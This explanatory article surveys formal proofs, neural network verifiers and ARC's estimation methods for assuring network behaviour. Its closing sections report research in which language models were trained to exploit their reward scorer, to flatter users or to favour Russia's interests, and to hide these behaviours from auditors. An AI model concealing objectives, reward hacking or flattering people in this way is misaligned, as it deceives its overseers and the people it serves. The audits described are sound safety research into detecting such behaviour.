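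The largest saving is possible because the head takes an average. In the sequence 7, 30, 50, 12, the effect of mixing 7 and 30 lies between the effects of using only 7s and only 30s. The calculation therefore only needs to check sequences that contain at most one number besides the largest and the last. That leaves about 87,000 combinations of largest, last and other number. Because order hardly matters, the calculation can also assume the worst order for each combination instead of trying every order.

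Another proof takes less computation by relying on how steeply attention rises with a number's size. Numbers well below the largest get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter, so the calculation replaces them all with whichever would most harm the model's output. The required gap between the largest number and the rest is usually between one and five. The proof counts sequences with a smaller gap as failures, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

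This proof guarantees 70.2% accuracy, but only 34.9% without a trick that keeps related quantities together. Suppose a calculation needs the lowest possible value of y + (−y), where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but finding the lowest value of each term separately uses y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, which gives −10. The trick avoids much of this error by moving the part that two terms share from one to the other before finding their lowest values.

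The calculation can also simplify the attention scores, which form a 64-by-64 table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it could attend to. Nearly every row has the same list of scores, which rise with the size of the number attended to. This pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, so the calculation can use it alone and add an allowance for the rest of the table.

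| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The head takes an average, and order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also, numbers well below the largest get little weight | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also, the attention scores follow one main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| As above, with the cheapest allowances for what is left over in the attention scores and the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

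The last two proofs save no computation on a network this small, partly because the researchers found no shortcut for the copying step and had to multiply it out in full. With the same proof strategy, the guaranteed accuracy was generally higher for networks whose attention followed the main pattern more closely, so it also measures how well the explanation fits.

Testing this network on ten thousand random sequences would take much less thought than proving its accuracy, and would give an estimate of 99.92%, give or take about 0.06 percentage points. But the proofs count sequences on which the network cannot fail, so an attacker choosing from those sequences could not find one that it gets wrong.

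Proofs that use the mechanism also scale better to longer inputs. According to the researchers' scaling formulas, if the network had to pick the largest of ten numbers instead of four, running it on every sequence would take about 170 billion times as much computation, while the calculation that gave 95.3% would take about six times as much.

### Ten errors that mostly cancel

Every explanation leaves something out, and a proof must assume that the omitted part does as much damage as it could. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 5 points, and the explanation ignores ten small effects, each of which can change the lead by up to 1 point in either direction. For one input they might be

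+0.9, −0.8, +0.7, −0.9, +0.6, −0.7, +0.8, −0.5, −0.9, +0.6

These add up to −0.2, so the lead is still 4.8 and the network is right. A proof that relies only on the limit of 1 point must subtract 10, so it counts this input as a failure. Knowing the sizes of the effects but not their signs would not be enough either, because the sizes add up to 7.4, which is more than the original lead of 5. If the effects were independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, their total would typically be about 1.8. For a thousand such effects, the typical total is about 18 and the worst case is 1,000.

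Errors grow faster still when the output of one step is the input of the next, because the limits multiply. Gross and colleagues met this problem in the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices (tables of weights). In one network, after they removed the main patterns, what remained changed the difference between any two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. This error is harmless, because one step up in size changes the score by about 7. But they could establish the 1.85 limit only by multiplying out the leftover matrices, which was the computation they wanted to avoid.

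A standard limit calculated from the product of all four matrices was 10.7. Calculating the same kind of limit for each matrix and multiplying the results gave 43, and the kind that takes the least computation gave 2,732. A limit of 2,732 is equivalent to about 390 steps in size, but the numbers span only 63, so a proof based on it guarantees nothing. The researchers devised a method that lowered the limit to 5.7 without multiplying out all four matrices.

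The limit that takes the least computation is about 1,500 times the true figure, equivalent to overestimating each of the four matrices by a factor of about six. With four more matrices like these, the overestimate would exceed a factor of 2 million. Gross and colleagues call the leftovers "structureless" and suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

They also replaced the leftover matrices with random numbers of the same spread, and the largest difference averaged 1.31. This is much closer to 1.85 than any of the limits, but about 30% too low, so assuming that the leftovers were random would have underestimated the error.

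### Two explanations that proved nothing

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a task for which other researchers had published two conflicting explanations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and should return the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in succession.

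Wu's team found a geometric pattern in the weights that both earlier explanations had missed. In an idealised network that followed this pattern exactly, the correct answer would lead by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so a single run would be enough to check it. The proof bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. For any pair where the difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must be right.

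The researchers trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 seconds for trying all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half. Yet trying every pair showed that the networks were almost perfectly accurate, including those without a guarantee. The researchers found that many of the networks on which the proof had failed departed from the pattern and did the task well by some means that nobody had fully explained.

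The team could not prove any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations. In a more familiar kind of check, supporters of one explanation had altered parts of a network and seen the output change roughly as they expected. Wu's team made the same alterations to a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. A successful proof therefore supports an explanation more strongly than these experiments do, but a failed proof is weaker evidence against one because the calculation may have been too conservative.

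### Verifiers that need no explanation

Researchers can also prove things about a network without understanding it, using automated tools called neural network verifiers. The user supplies a range of inputs and a property that the output must have. The most common property is local robustness, which means that the network will classify a particular image the same way as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount.

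For example, the three-neuron network r(a − b) + r(b) − r(−b) outputs the larger of a and b. If a is between 4 and 6 and b is between 0 and 2, the output must be between 4 and 6. The simplest verifiers calculate the range of each term separately and then combine them. The first term is between 2 and 6, the second is between 0 and 2, and the third is 0, so they give a range of 2 to 8 for the output. This range is correct but loose, because the calculation ignores that the first two terms contain the same b.

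A verifier can split the range of b in half and treat each half separately, which narrows the result to between 3 and 7, and it can keep splitting. The best tools also carry formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. Here the formula a − b + b reduces to a, which gives the exact answer. In larger networks, some neurons may be either on or off within the range, and each one can double the number of cases.

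Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported eleven teams and 30 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The average time limit was a little over two minutes.

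The smallest network had about a hundred weights, and the largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, had 138 million. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the VGG-16 problems allowed only a single pixel to change. One long-standing set of problems uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. The two transformers that classified images had only about 70,000 weights each and got about 60% of ordinary test images right. The language networks had about 4,000 weights each and classified sentences that a language model had already converted into lists of 30 numbers.

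Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier proved that the answer was right and that no pixel change of up to 2/255 of full brightness would alter it. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes four times as large, classified 57.2% of images correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

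The tools can be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner and 955 from the last-placed tool, whose author partly blames a late bug. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if a tool wrongly reports a proof, they find out only when another tool produces a counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

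These robustness proofs also cover much less than those of Gross and colleagues, which apply to all 16.8 million sequences. A proof for one photograph covers only images almost identical to it.

### Towards language models

In 2026 several researchers tried to get guarantees for language models about the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, which was released in 2019 and has roughly 124 million weights. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used the task that OpenAI had traced in its sparse models, which is to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it. Attempts to find a mechanism in the trained network and verify it unchanged failed, so Somani rebuilt the network, replacing some of its operations with simpler functions and some of its attention heads with short, readable programs. The simpler functions raised the network's prediction error on ordinary text by about 2%.

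In the rebuilt network, a circuit with three connections chose the right quotation mark for all 1,280 prompts on a fixed list. The checker also confirmed that small disturbances to the circuit's final internal values would not change the choice. All this took 67 seconds. The guarantee covers only the list, and the checker found a counterexample outside it. When the task used brackets instead of quotation marks, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. In a much smaller network, Somani had also found that ordinary retraining after such a replacement restored performance by routing the computation around the inserted program.

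Researchers often explain part of a large model by training a simpler stand-in for it and interpreting that instead. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used verifiers to prove limits on how far the stand-in for each layer of GPT-2 can differ from the real computation when someone rewords the input. The limits were higher for later layers, where the researchers also managed to produce larger differences, so the stand-ins really do match those layers less well. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut its limit by about 90%. Verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model, so each proof covers only one layer, and the researchers estimated the range of values entering that layer from examples instead of proving it.

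The guarantees in related work are also narrow. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) guarantees which parts of an input an attention head will concentrate on, but only for inputs very close to the original. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates the search in vision models for circuits with provable guarantees.

### Would faster proving change the cost?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, funded the work on the largest of four numbers but doubts that such guarantees can work for large networks. Its founder, Paul Christiano, had already said in his 2023 talk *Formalizing Explanations of Neural Network Behaviors* that formal proofs of model properties seemed "far out of reach both in theory and practice". ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* keeps the aim of verifying that a network will not behave dangerously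 in unforeseen situations, but replaces the proof with a heuristic explanation, an argument that assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out.

Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI" are more hopeful. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described this approach in 2024. It requires a mathematical model of the world in which an AI system acts, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Advocates expect AI to do much of this work, so they see the effort that proofs now take as temporary.

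Events in 2026 support them on the cost of labour. AI agents wrote the compression program lean-zip and proved it correct. In the verification competition, a tool called vibecheck came second. Two researchers, one of them a competition organiser, built it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

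AI could also reduce how much errors compound. It might find patterns in what people had taken for noise, as Wu's team found a pattern that others had missed. It might also invent better ways of limiting errors, like the trick that raised a guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%. But if the apparent noise really is noise, there is no pattern to find, and a short proof may not exist. Computers can multiply out more matrices than before, but they cannot try every input to a language model, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^4,699 forms.

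Changing the network looks more promising than speeding up the proofs. Retraining a stand-in and rebuilding GPT-2 both made proofs easier by reducing what the explanation left out. So far the drawback has been lower accuracy or a very narrow claim, and nobody has shown how much worse it would be for a model thousands of times larger.

Faster proving helps even less with the lack of a specification. Nobody has stated "give sound medical advice" as exactly as "return the largest of four numbers". A precise specification can also fail to cover the errors that matter. The paper label that made CLIP misclassify an apple changed the pixels by far more than 2/255, so a proof of robustness to changes of up to 2/255 would not have ruled out the mistake. AI can draft specifications, but people still have to judge whether a draft describes what they need. They also have to check the model of the world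 against measurements, as engineers do for a wing or a reactor.

Part of the disagreement is about what to prove. ARC wants to explain trained networks as they are, while a supporter of guaranteed safe AI may be content to prove something about the software around the network. For example, a neural network could set a boiler's burner while a short program, proved correct, shuts the burner off above the temperature limit. Nobody would then need a proof about the network's weights, because a simple program can recognise a dangerous temperature. A program can also check a proof that comes with AI-written code, if someone has specified what the code should do. This approach doesn't work for medical advice, because no short program can tell whether a page of it is dangerous.

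## Can analysing a network beat sampling it?

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst that any unexplained part could do, so ARC proposes making a best guess instead. For example, a mathematician can treat π's decimal digits as random and estimate, without a proof, that one in ten is a zero. This is a heuristic explanation, which people must be ready to revise if they find structure it left out.

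Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When Olah's team explained how InceptionV1 detects curves, they assumed that no other neurons were cancelling out the signals they had traced. A proof would have had to rule out such cancellation.

ARC wrote a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of four numbers. The explanation gave estimates much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs did. But unlike a valid proof, an estimate can overstate the accuracy.

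### Counting surprises

ARC measures the quality of an explanation by how much surprise it leaves. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one heads from a fair coin carries 1 bit and ten in a row carry 10. The total surprise is the number of bits in the explanation plus the number that remain given the explanation.

ARC's example is a small logic circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, which makes 256 combinations. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half that read the same eight inputs. Each half has seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations.

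Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Someone then notices that the final gate is an OR. On random inputs, an OR gate gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE carries 0.415 bits and the total falls to about 106. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes 1 more bit, because it could equally have been an AND.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. In the first layer, one half has a NOT wherever the other half lacks one, and in later layers the two halves match. This makes the halves more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of a TRUE to 78%. But the pattern covers 15 pairs of positions and uses 15 bits, and it saves barely more than that.

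Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Together with the pattern of NOTs, this makes the bottom half the exact opposite of the top half, just as "not A, or not B" is the opposite of "A and B". One of two opposites must be true, which fully explains the surprising result.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
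|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Whoever designed the circuit chose the top half at random and built the bottom half as its negation, which fixed 23 two-way choices. The explanation also has 23 bits, so there is no reason to look for a better one. Here the best explanation amounts to a proof, but ARC doesn't expect this in general. For a function designed to scramble its input, people may never do better than treating the output as random.

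### Matching a sampler

Engineers usually want a number, such as how often a model fails, and they can already get one by sampling, so ARC uses sampling as its benchmark. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that for every kind of network, some method can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The method is given the network's weights and a short explanation of their structure.

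Write M(x) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. A sampler who runs the network 1/ε² times and averages the results has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of M(x). With ε = 0.01, that takes 10,000 runs. The conjecture is that an estimator G with about the same running time can achieve

(G(θ, π, ε) − average of M(x))² ≤ ε² × variance of M(x)

where π is an explanation roughly no longer than the list of weights.

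This has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, c, chosen at random, and requiring accuracy on average over c. For example, if c were the opening of a prompt and x the rest, G would have to estimate the average output for openings that nobody had picked in advance. An explanation no longer than the weights is too short to contain a separate answer for each opening.

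The estimate must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main rule is never to assume that untried inputs behave like tried ones. If an explanation implies an average output of 0, and someone runs the network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time, a sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2^n, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs with the others. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator has to be given that explanation.

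ARC thinks this cautious method could keep up with sampling because any result too unlikely to be chance must have a cause in the network's structure. For example, a circuit with 100 true-or-false inputs might output TRUE 49% of the time, rather than the 50% a simple guess would give. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. But if the explanation shows that only ten of the inputs affect the output, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of those ten and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512 combinations, it can try those and count each of the rest as 50% likely to output TRUE. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, half that of 512 random samples.

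ARC hopes to do far better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, the conditions are independent, and each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-18. A sampler would need around 10^18 runs to see one, but about three million runs are enough for a rough estimate of how common each condition is, and multiplying the three estimates gives an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

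### Passing bell curves through a network

ARC tested the idea on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026). Every layer has the same number of neurons, n, called the width. The weights are random, and the inputs are drawn independently from a bell curve. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights, without running it.

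The method follows a whole distribution of inputs through the network at once, describing it with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages. Second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, which measure how much each neuron varies and how far pairs of neurons rise and fall together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure departures from one.

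Each layer first forms weighted sums, whose cumulants follow exact rules. If the incoming values have averages μ and covariances Σ, and the layer's weights form a matrix W, the sums have averages Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ. The layer then sets negative sums to zero, a step the method has to approximate. If a sum follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's output has average 0.399 and variance 0.341.

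The errors come from assuming that a neuron's sum follows a bell curve. In a very small network where two independent neurons of this kind feed a third with weights of 0.6 and −0.8, the third neuron's sum has an average of −0.080 and a standard deviation of 0.584. If the sum followed a bell curve, the neuron's average output would be 0.195, but the exact answer is 0.160. The estimate is too high because a sum of only two such values is far from bell-shaped. A sum of 256 is usually much closer to a bell curve, and third-order cumulants correct part of the remaining difference.

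The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. For networks of a given depth, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows, but tracking more cumulants takes more computation.

ARC's researchers proved that their method can do better than sampling on this trade-off. To reach a squared error of ε², a sampler needs about 1/ε² runs, each with about n² multiplications per layer, so the time grows as n²/ε². The time for the best version of ARC's method grows as n/ε², which is less by a factor of n. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, that would make it 1,000 times faster, multiplied by a constant that depends on the depth. The theorem requires a fixed depth, a squared error of order 1/n² or smaller, and polynomial activation functions. The function that replaces negative sums with zero isn't a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary networks, and the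 evidence for those comes from experiments.

In those experiments, the researchers used networks up to 256 neurons wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers (the layers before the output). They took the average of 17 billion samples as the true answer. For networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, their best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million. These versions typically needed between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation for the same error, and sometimes less. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. Spacing the samples more evenly, a standard improvement on random sampling, gained at most a factor of about ten.

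With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. ARC conjectures that the squared error grows as the depth to the power K, so doubling the depth would multiply it by eight when K is 3. A sampler's error doesn't grow with depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method is often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code.

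Setting a benchmark improved the method. ARC had described the basic technique in 2022, but its researchers later found two essential details, including calculating each neuron's variance exactly. When they removed both, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider. They write that they found these details only because they had set out to beat sampling.

### Events too rare to sample

ARC cares most about rare events, because a model might run billions of times after release and a single failure could be a disaster. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

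To create rare events in a random network, the researchers changed the last step so that the network outputs 1 if a sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. They allowed their method about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. For events rarer than one in 5,695, sampling that many runs is less accurate than always answering zero, because it usually finds no such events and otherwise overestimates badly. ARC's method had a typical error of less than 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million. It beat every alternative for probabilities down to about two in a hundred million. For still rarer events, no method was much better than answering zero.

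Rare events are hard for this approach because small errors in describing a distribution become large ones in its tail. A value drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.6 exceeds 3 about 0.3 times in a million. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger, at 0.66, the probability is almost ten times higher. So even for random networks, the method is far from being able to estimate probabilities as small as the 10^-18 in the three-conditions example.

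ARC had already tried to estimate the probability of rare events in trained language models, with less success. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes its 2024 experiments on transformers with one, two or four layers. The researchers fed them eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or shuffled English words. For each kind, they picked 256 words or characters that the model would produce next with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, too few for most of these events to occur even once in plain sampling.

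Importance sampling did best. The tester picks inputs that make the event likely, then gives each result less weight to compensate. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a word that turns up once in a million prompts, the tester can put the word in half of all prompts and count each failure as two millionths of a failure. The methods closer to ARC's own approach fitted a distribution to values inside the network or at its output and extrapolated to the rare event. One split the internal values into two parts, assumed that these were independent, and recombined them to make many artificial samples from a few real ones. It did better than a simpler method that fitted a bell curve.

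That was a negative result for ARC, because importance sampling is still a kind of testing. But importance sampling works only if the tester can find inputs that cause the event. ARC gives the example of a model that scrambles its input into a 256-bit number called a SHA-256 code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling fails completely. Treating the output as random immediately gives the chosen code a probability of 2^-256. The experiments were also narrow. Each covered a single word or character of output, and the words of the input were independent of each other.

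### Trained networks

Low-order cumulants are enough for a wide random network because it has no learned structure. Training can make particular combinations of neurons matter, and the important departures from a bell curve may then be high-order ones, which the method drops. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, which proves a statement for the simplest case and then shows that each case leads to the next. Every network starts out random, and ARC hopes to update its explanation at each step of training. If finding the explanation takes no longer than training, the total time will at most double.

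ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, shows how much work remains. ARC's researchers have spent the most time on a family of networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The simplest of the three networks they describe has ten weights and takes two numbers as input. They showed that it decides by comparing multiples of the two numbers, and that in the cases that matter the multipliers agree to within one part in about 2,000. It therefore errs only when the numbers are almost equal, on about one random input in 13,000 by their calculation. This closely matched the measured rate, which would take tens of thousands of runs to estimate by sampling. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise. Training plausibly needed about that much selection to produce the network, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

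The next network takes three numbers as input, has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC more or less understands how the network works, and estimated its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling would.

The method failed on a network with 432 weights that takes lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do, which is mostly to keep track of the largest number seen so far with one recent number left out. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't explain the other 11 neurons or deal with the errors in their approximations. They write that estimating the original network's accuracy as efficiently as a sampler would be "a major research breakthrough". A tester can estimate that accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points by running the network on 10,000 random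 lists.

### When structure goes unnoticed

Wrongly assuming independence can make an estimate far too optimistic. In the three-conditions example, suppose the conditions share a hidden cause and all hold at once on one input in a trillion. The estimate of 10^-18 is then too low by a factor of a million. Almost certainly, none of the three million runs that measured the separate conditions would contain all three, so those runs would not reveal the mistake. If the conditions always occurred together, the runs would probably include a few joint cases, which would reveal it.

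The logic circuit is a milder case. Someone who has noticed only the final OR gate would predict TRUE on 75% of inputs. If that were right, twenty random runs would all give TRUE only 0.3% of the time, so getting that result would cast doubt on the prediction. Sampling therefore reveals missed structure when that structure affects common outcomes, but ARC most wants estimates for events too rare to sample.

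In an account of the research that ARC published in 2026, a member of its staff accepts that an estimator built on such assumptions "could have terrible performance". ARC's answer is that if the true figure differs from the estimate by more than chance allows, some structure must be responsible, and someone can find it and add it to the explanation. Even if this is right, it helps only after someone has noticed that the estimate failed.

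ARC also suggests testing an estimator on many versions of a network, made by adding random noise to its weights or by retraining it from different starting points. This would expose a method that had been right about one network by luck. However, a low average error across a thousand networks is weak evidence that the estimator will be accurate on one that someone has designed to mislead. Counting surprises has a similar limit, because it can reveal gaps in an explanation of observed behaviour but can't reveal behaviour that has never occurred.

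Deliberate concealment may make the problem worse. Most cryptographers believe a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If training scrambled a network's weights in the same way, studying the finished network would be no better than sampling its outputs. ARC therefore wants to watch the whole training process and record each piece of structure as it forms.

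This makes the evidence harder for outsiders to check. An explanation could be as long as the network and just as unreadable, and ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify it. For example, a training procedure might try a great many networks and keep one with an exceptionally high average output. Someone who watched the training could report that average, but might have no short way to prove it from the weights. To trust the estimate, a regulator would then have to trust the process that produced the explanation, including whoever ran it.

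### Objections and plans

ARC has highlighted on its blog a critique by David Matolcsi, who worked there until January 2025. He worries mainly about facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and ARC has to accept this as a brute fact about the training data. But if ARC accepts brute facts, it needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as another one.

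ARC has since clarified that it is willing to learn facts about the inputs by sampling them, but wants to explain everything the network does with them. According to the 2026 account, training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, or even to fool them, while nobody has shaped the world's data to do so.

Rare events still pose a difficulty. In one of Matolcsi's examples, a model misbehaves only when a prompt is untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of a prompt having all three would be 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, and no analysis of the model's weights would show how strong that tendency is.

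Another of Matolcsi's objections would apply even to a perfect estimate. A model could behave well until someone shows it the prime factors of a huge number that people can't yet factorise. Until then, a random prompt has practically no chance of containing those factors, so the estimated probability of disaster would also be practically zero, and training the model to lower it further would have no useful effect. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged the problem but had not proposed a solution.

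He also pointed out that in ARC's only experiments on rare events, importance sampling had worked better. The 2026 results partly answer this, since ARC's method clearly beat sampling on random networks. But his doubts were about trained models that use language and search the internet, and the method does little to remove them because it can't yet handle 432 trained weights.

ARC's current plan has four stages. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it forms, turn that structure into an explanation, use the explanation to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. In the random-network experiments, the researchers took a small step towards the last stage by using their estimates to train one tiny network to imitate another. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training.

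According to the 2026 account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example for the second stage, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The plan also needs an exact mathematical definition of a catastrophe, which ARC has spent little time on recently. Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

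## Do explanations of large language models predict what the models do?

ARC aims for a numerical estimate, but few other researchers who study large models do. Most explain one behaviour or one component, then change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as they expected. This check shows whether the explanation holds for the inputs they used. To skip a test, an engineer also needs to know that the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on inputs the researchers didn't use to develop it.

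Most of this work relies on a few tools. One is the probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To build a probe that detects lies, researchers record a model's activations during honest and dishonest answers, then fit the weights to separate the two groups.

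A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the activations at one layer as a combination of a few patterns. These patterns, called features, come from a list of thousands or millions. The training doesn't need labelled examples, and researchers name each feature afterwards for the kind of text that activates it. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces some behaviour by itself.

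Researchers also change a model's activations while it runs. Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Steering adds a pattern to the activations, such as one that distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones.

### Brackets in the wrong order

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets. Strings labelled true were properly nested, like (())(), and strings labelled false had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore get every training example right either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules disagree on strings such as )(, which has one bracket of each kind but in the wrong order, and the training data contained no such strings.

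All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they handled 1,000 unfamiliar ones in different ways. Some applied the nesting rule and others counted brackets. A few single-layer networks answered according to the first bracket alone, which they didn't do on familiar strings.

The researchers could largely predict which networks would apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings by studying the networks' attention on familiar ones. Some networks had an attention head that distinguished positions where more closing than opening brackets had appeared up to that point from other positions, and these networks usually applied the rule.

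A similar prediction worked for 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. Their training data, which included sentences like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary. Networks with an attention head that concentrated on the main clause's auxiliary tended to follow the second rule on sentences where the two rules gave different results.

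Li and colleagues then ablated the bracket networks by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. This reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Ablation made the nesting rule less reliable in networks with one type of bracket-tracking head, as expected, but more reliable in networks with a more common type. Heads of the more common type had therefore been interfering with the rule they predicted. The effects of ablation on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of only 0.24, so intervening on familiar inputs, the usual way to check an explanation, would have been a poor guide to the unfamiliar ones.

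The more common attention heads resemble the extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors, which predicted sudden death even though suppressing them did not prevent it. A reliable predictor may be enough for assurance, because an engineer who only wants to know how a network will behave doesn't need to know what causes the behaviour.

But the researchers learned that the symptom was reliable by testing all 270 networks on unfamiliar strings. An engineer with a 271st network could rely on those tests, as a bridge designer relies on earlier tests of steel. The developer of a large language model has only a few comparable models and no list of the rules they might have learned. Li and colleagues accept that their method may be hard to extend to such models.

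### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers can also hide a fault in a model and see whether auditors find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The experiment doesn't show how much of the teams' success came from interpretability and how much from searching the training data. One model and four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate.

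In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of a language model and trained the versions not to confess. One behaviour was constant flattery, and another was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

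The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. The most useful addition was a second AI model that wrote many fragments of text for the audited model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. The next most useful additions also didn't involve the model's internals.

Internal tools helped less, and only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations instead. When models had received the stronger training against confessing, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with internal tools than without them.

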